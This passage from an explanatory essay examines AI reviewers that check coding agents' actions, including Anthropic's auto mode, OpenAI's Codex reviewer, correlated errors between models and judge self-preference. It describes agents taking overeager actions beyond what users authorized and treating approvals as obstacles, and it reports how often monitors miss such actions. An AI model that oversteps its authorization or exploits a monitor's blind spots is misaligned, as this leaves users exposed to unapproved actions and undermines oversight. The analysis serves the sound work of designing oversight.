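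A developer could reduce the problem by scoring whether a task was needed separately from whether the user approved it. A programmer could examine the old code and write down what it needs before reading the agent's proposal. Or the developer could randomly postpone some approved rewrites, with the users' consent, and compare how much trouble the old and new code cause over the following year. Developers might be tempted to train on approvals instead, because they arrive within seconds and take almost no effort to collect.

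## A second AI model as the reviewer

People approve almost every prompt and review a shrinking share of the code agents write, so developers have begun to use a second model as the reviewer. A model costs little to run and doesn't tire. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of them, and that rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The low cost matters most for small tasks. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, having a person review $20 tasks at $1 per review lost $160. Suppose a model costs 5 cents per review, catches eight of the ten unneeded tasks and refuses 1 percent of the needed ones. It prevents $160 of waste, and after subtracting $36 for wrongful refusals and $5 in fees, the net gain is $119. These error rates are invented, and the published rates for real systems measure something other than whether a task was needed.

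### How Claude Code's automated check works

Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, launched in March 2026. It uses a separate model to block actions, including those that "escalate beyond the task scope", according to the documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

In the original version, as Anthropic's engineers described it, the agent could read files and edit code inside the user's project without any check. Most other actions, such as running a command that deletes data, went to the reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gave an immediate yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer was no, it reconsidered the action, reasoning step by step. If the answer was still no, the agent received the reason and looked for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user had to step in.

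| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The overeager actions came from real sessions where the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. The second stage removes nearly all the needless refusals but lets more of these actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

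Most of the check's refusals may still be needless. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the check would correctly block 83 of every 100,000 actions and needlessly block about 400. Needless refusals are less serious here than they were for the patients in Boston, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, gives a secondhand account of a less favorable result from a stress test with 128 invented scenarios. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, and 70 percent when the count covered only the kinds of action that reach the reviewer. According to the article, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. The test used different cases, and the gap shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases the tester picks.

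OpenAI uses a similar system for its agent Codex and calls it a "reviewer swap" because a separate agent makes the decisions a person would otherwise make. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of escalated actions that users had also approved. It refused 90.3 percent of overeager actions in a synthetic test set. That miss rate of about 10 percent looks better than Anthropic's 17 percent, but invented violations may be easier to recognize than real ones. The researchers note that developers train the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat a required approval as one more obstacle, which is a good reason to use a separate reviewer.

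Neither system would show whether Greta Harrison needs her order code rewritten. Anthropic's original version doesn't check edits inside her own project, which make up most of the rewrite. If the agent asks first and she agrees, the reviewer has even less reason to object, because she has authorized the work.

### When two reviewers miss the same thing

A client who worries about missed problems could add another reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the unneeded tasks. If their errors are independent, both miss p² of them. To allow for shared errors, record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's record then has a variance of p(1 − p), and if the two records have a correlation of ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p). Adding this to the independent rate gives:

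both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table shows the result for 1,000 unneeded tasks when p is 20 percent, so that the first reviewer misses 200.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Extra tasks the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 160 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 128 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 64 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The same formula applies to an agent and a single reviewer. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 unneeded tasks and proposes 200 of them, mistaking them for needed ones. A reviewer that misses 20 percent of all unneeded tasks would approve 40 of the 200 if its errors were independent of the agent's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would approve 136, or 68 percent.

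A reviewer's miss rate therefore has to be measured on tasks that agents actually proposed. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions meet that standard. But an action entered the set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out mistakes that the agent and everyone else overlooked.

Even people and models share some errors. Anthropic's check missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught only six of those, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked. Some commands may have looked less dangerous than others. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

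### How similar are models' errors?

Models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had more options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

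Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, regardless of which company made the models. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that correctly answer a mislabeled question would count as making the same mistake.

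Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for how often accurate models would agree anyway:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models agree only as much as independent models with the same accuracies would by chance. Observed agreement takes into account the probability that each model gives to every answer. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

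Neither of these measures is the ρ in the formula, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ directly in current models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8 percent and a correlation of 0.56, two judges are both wrong 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent.

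The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. The next table assumes that these figures hold for reviewers of proposed tasks, that each reviewer has the same error rate for needed and unneeded tasks, and that either reviewer can refuse a task.

| Added to a leading model with 8% errors | Unneeded tasks both miss | Needed tasks that at least one refuses |
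|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% errors, ρ = 0.56) | 4.8% | 11% |
| A small open-weight model (34% errors, ρ = 0.07) | 3.6% | 38% |

Because it is independent, the small model prevents slightly more waste, but it also refuses more than three times as many needed tasks. Most clients would do better with the second leading model or with no second reviewer.

A capable reviewer whose errors differ from the agent's would be a better choice, but the company name is a poor guide to whether two models' errors differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together. If the combined text compresses unusually well, the two answers share patterns. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs of models with the least similar writing had about half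 as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167), though even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

Some pairs of leading models may be much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude's and Gemini's scores across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while several other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with Claude and Gemini at 0.74. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are correlations between scores or forecasting errors, not between misses, so they can't be used directly in the formula. They suggest that a client should measure a pair of models on the kind of work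 they will review.

### Reviewers that favor similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also had nine models judge, without seeing the correct answers, whether the answers of 39 models were right. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a large Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

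Shared errors can produce this pattern even if the judge doesn't prefer similar models, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their right answers as wrong. A reviewer weaker than Harrison's agent might likewise reject a needed task because it misjudges the problem.

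*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolates favoritism more directly. Models from four open-weight families compared answers written by other models, never their own. The study kept the answering family fixed and changed the judge, so that differences in answer quality wouldn't be mistaken for favoritism. Each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the others. Judges also tended to favor text that they could predict easily, and adjusting for this tendency reduced the estimated favoritism by 61 percent.

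Some earlier estimates of favoritism were probably too high. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with others of similar ability. This removed nearly all of the apparent preference for their own answers on mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a general-knowledge test. The bias also varies in strength between models. In tests with images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a relatively strong preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and a weak one in GPT-4o.

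If the same preference applies to code, a reviewer from the agent's model family would tend to favor the proposed rewrite for its style over Harrison's old, human-written code, even if the old code worked well.

### Whether the reviewer should read the agent's reasons

A first opinion can sway the physician giving the second, and an agent's explanation could sway a reviewing model in the same way. Anthropic therefore shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's text and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The engineers wanted the reviewer to judge what the agent did without seeing the agent's arguments for it.

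When the engineers included the agent's text and the material it had read, the reviewer did worse on the overeager actions. When they withheld both of these and the user's messages, it missed fewer overeager actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. The first result is weak evidence for withholding the agent's reasons. The engineers don't give the size of the drop, and the test set had only 52 cases. They also describe adding the reasons and the other material together, so the reviewer may have done worse because it had more to read, not because the agent persuaded it.

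OpenAI's reviewer receives more information, because Codex sends it the planned action and recent context (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that OpenAI's code-reviewing model did much better when it could see the whole project instead of only the changed lines.

These findings are compatible, because the code is evidence while the agent's explanation is partly meant to persuade. To judge the rewrite, a reviewer needs to see Harrison's code and any record of failed orders, but not the agent's claim that the code is dangerous. Hiding that claim would keep unneeded tasks from gaining an advantage when the agent describes them as urgent. However, the reviewer could then refuse a needed task because its purpose isn't obvious from the code. To reduce that risk, the reviewer might record a provisional verdict first and read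 the explanation only if it intends to refuse. This would help protect such tasks, but reading the explanation could also lead the reviewer to reverse some correct refusals.

### Who supplies and pays the reviewer

When an AI reviews a coding agent's work, it currently tends to come from the same product as the agent. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly from 2025, and found AI reviews for 8.8 percent of them. In 84 percent of the reviewed cases, at least one reviewer came from the agent's own product, though this varied widely. GitHub's Copilot mostly reviewed its own pull requests, but other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

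The agent's vendor can offer a reviewer cheaply and connect it to everything the agent does. But a vendor that charges by use earns more when the reviewer approves more work. Anthropic stopped charging for its check on most subscription plans in August 2026, which makes review affordable for Harrison but also gives Anthropic a reason to keep each check short. Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though that doesn't show they needed the extra work.

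Clients can also use a rival company's model. GitHub offers what it calls a "second opinion", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviews a Claude agent's plans and code. GitHub (2026) later added the reverse, with Claude reviewing an agent that runs on a GPT model. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. On a benchmark of difficult coding problems, the reviewer closed about three-quarters of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus.

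GitHub compared this arrangement with Sonnet working alone, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from using a rival's model or from having any second look. GPT-5.4 may also be a better programmer than Sonnet. The review is advisory, and it often happens only when the agent requests it, as if surgeons could choose which of their own cases needed a second opinion. Users can also request a review.

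Switching to a rival company's model probably changes the financial motive behind the review more than it changes the errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The rival's motive isn't necessarily better either, because a company that sells its own coding agent could gain if its reviewer often found fault with a competitor's agent.

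Harrison could instead choose a reviewer herself and pay a fixed fee per case, whatever the verdict. This would avoid both the vendor's interest in approvals and the reward for refusals in Medicare's WISeR pilot. But choosing a reviewer is hard for someone who can't judge code, because the review is a credence good too. GitHub's tool chooses the reviewer for the user, picking a model that contrasts with the agent's, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*.

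An organization that represents many small clients could choose a reviewer better by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, such as reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Hossain and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy and shared errors from a small set of trusted examples, and their own methods needed about 100. The organization would have to keep repeating the tests. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that several results for leading models had changed six weeks later under the same instructions, although one model's developer had announced no new version.

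### What checking can and cannot settle

The best reason for optimism is that checking a proposal can be easier than producing it. An agent has to understand how all of Harrison's order system works to rewrite it, but a reviewer may only have to compare the payments with the orders to refute the claim that the system keeps losing orders. Goel, Strüber and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise where checking an answer is easier than producing it, though they expect similarity between models to matter there too.

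Models can also apply detailed written criteria to every case. In *Confidently Wrong*, leading models decided whether applicants were eligible for benefits and whether policies covered claims. In the March 2026 tests, none approved an ineligible applicant or an uncovered claim. Their errors occurred when one exception modified another. In an authorization program, such errors would be wrongful refusals, so a reviewer that makes no bad approvals may still be unfair.

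Written criteria don't guarantee consistency. When Awuni and colleagues showed their AI judges the same two answers in the opposite order, the judges reversed their choice 55 percent of the time. Those were older models expressing a general preference, and a newer model with precise rules would probably do better. A client can easily test a model's consistency by submitting the same proposal twice with the details rearranged.

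Whether a task is needed is harder to judge because it depends on what the client wants. Anthropic's reviewer already makes errors on the simpler question of whether a user agreed to an action. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

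Two accurate reviewers could agree on every fact about the code and still not know whether Harrison needs the rewrite. It may save her money if she plans to add three delivery services next year, but it is a waste if she intends to close the shop in the spring. She could write her plans down for the reviewer, but she may not realize which of them affect the code. The reviewer could instead ask whether she expects to add delivery services and how long she will keep the shop open. She can answer without reading any code, and the reviewer can then work out whether the rewrite would pay for itself in time.
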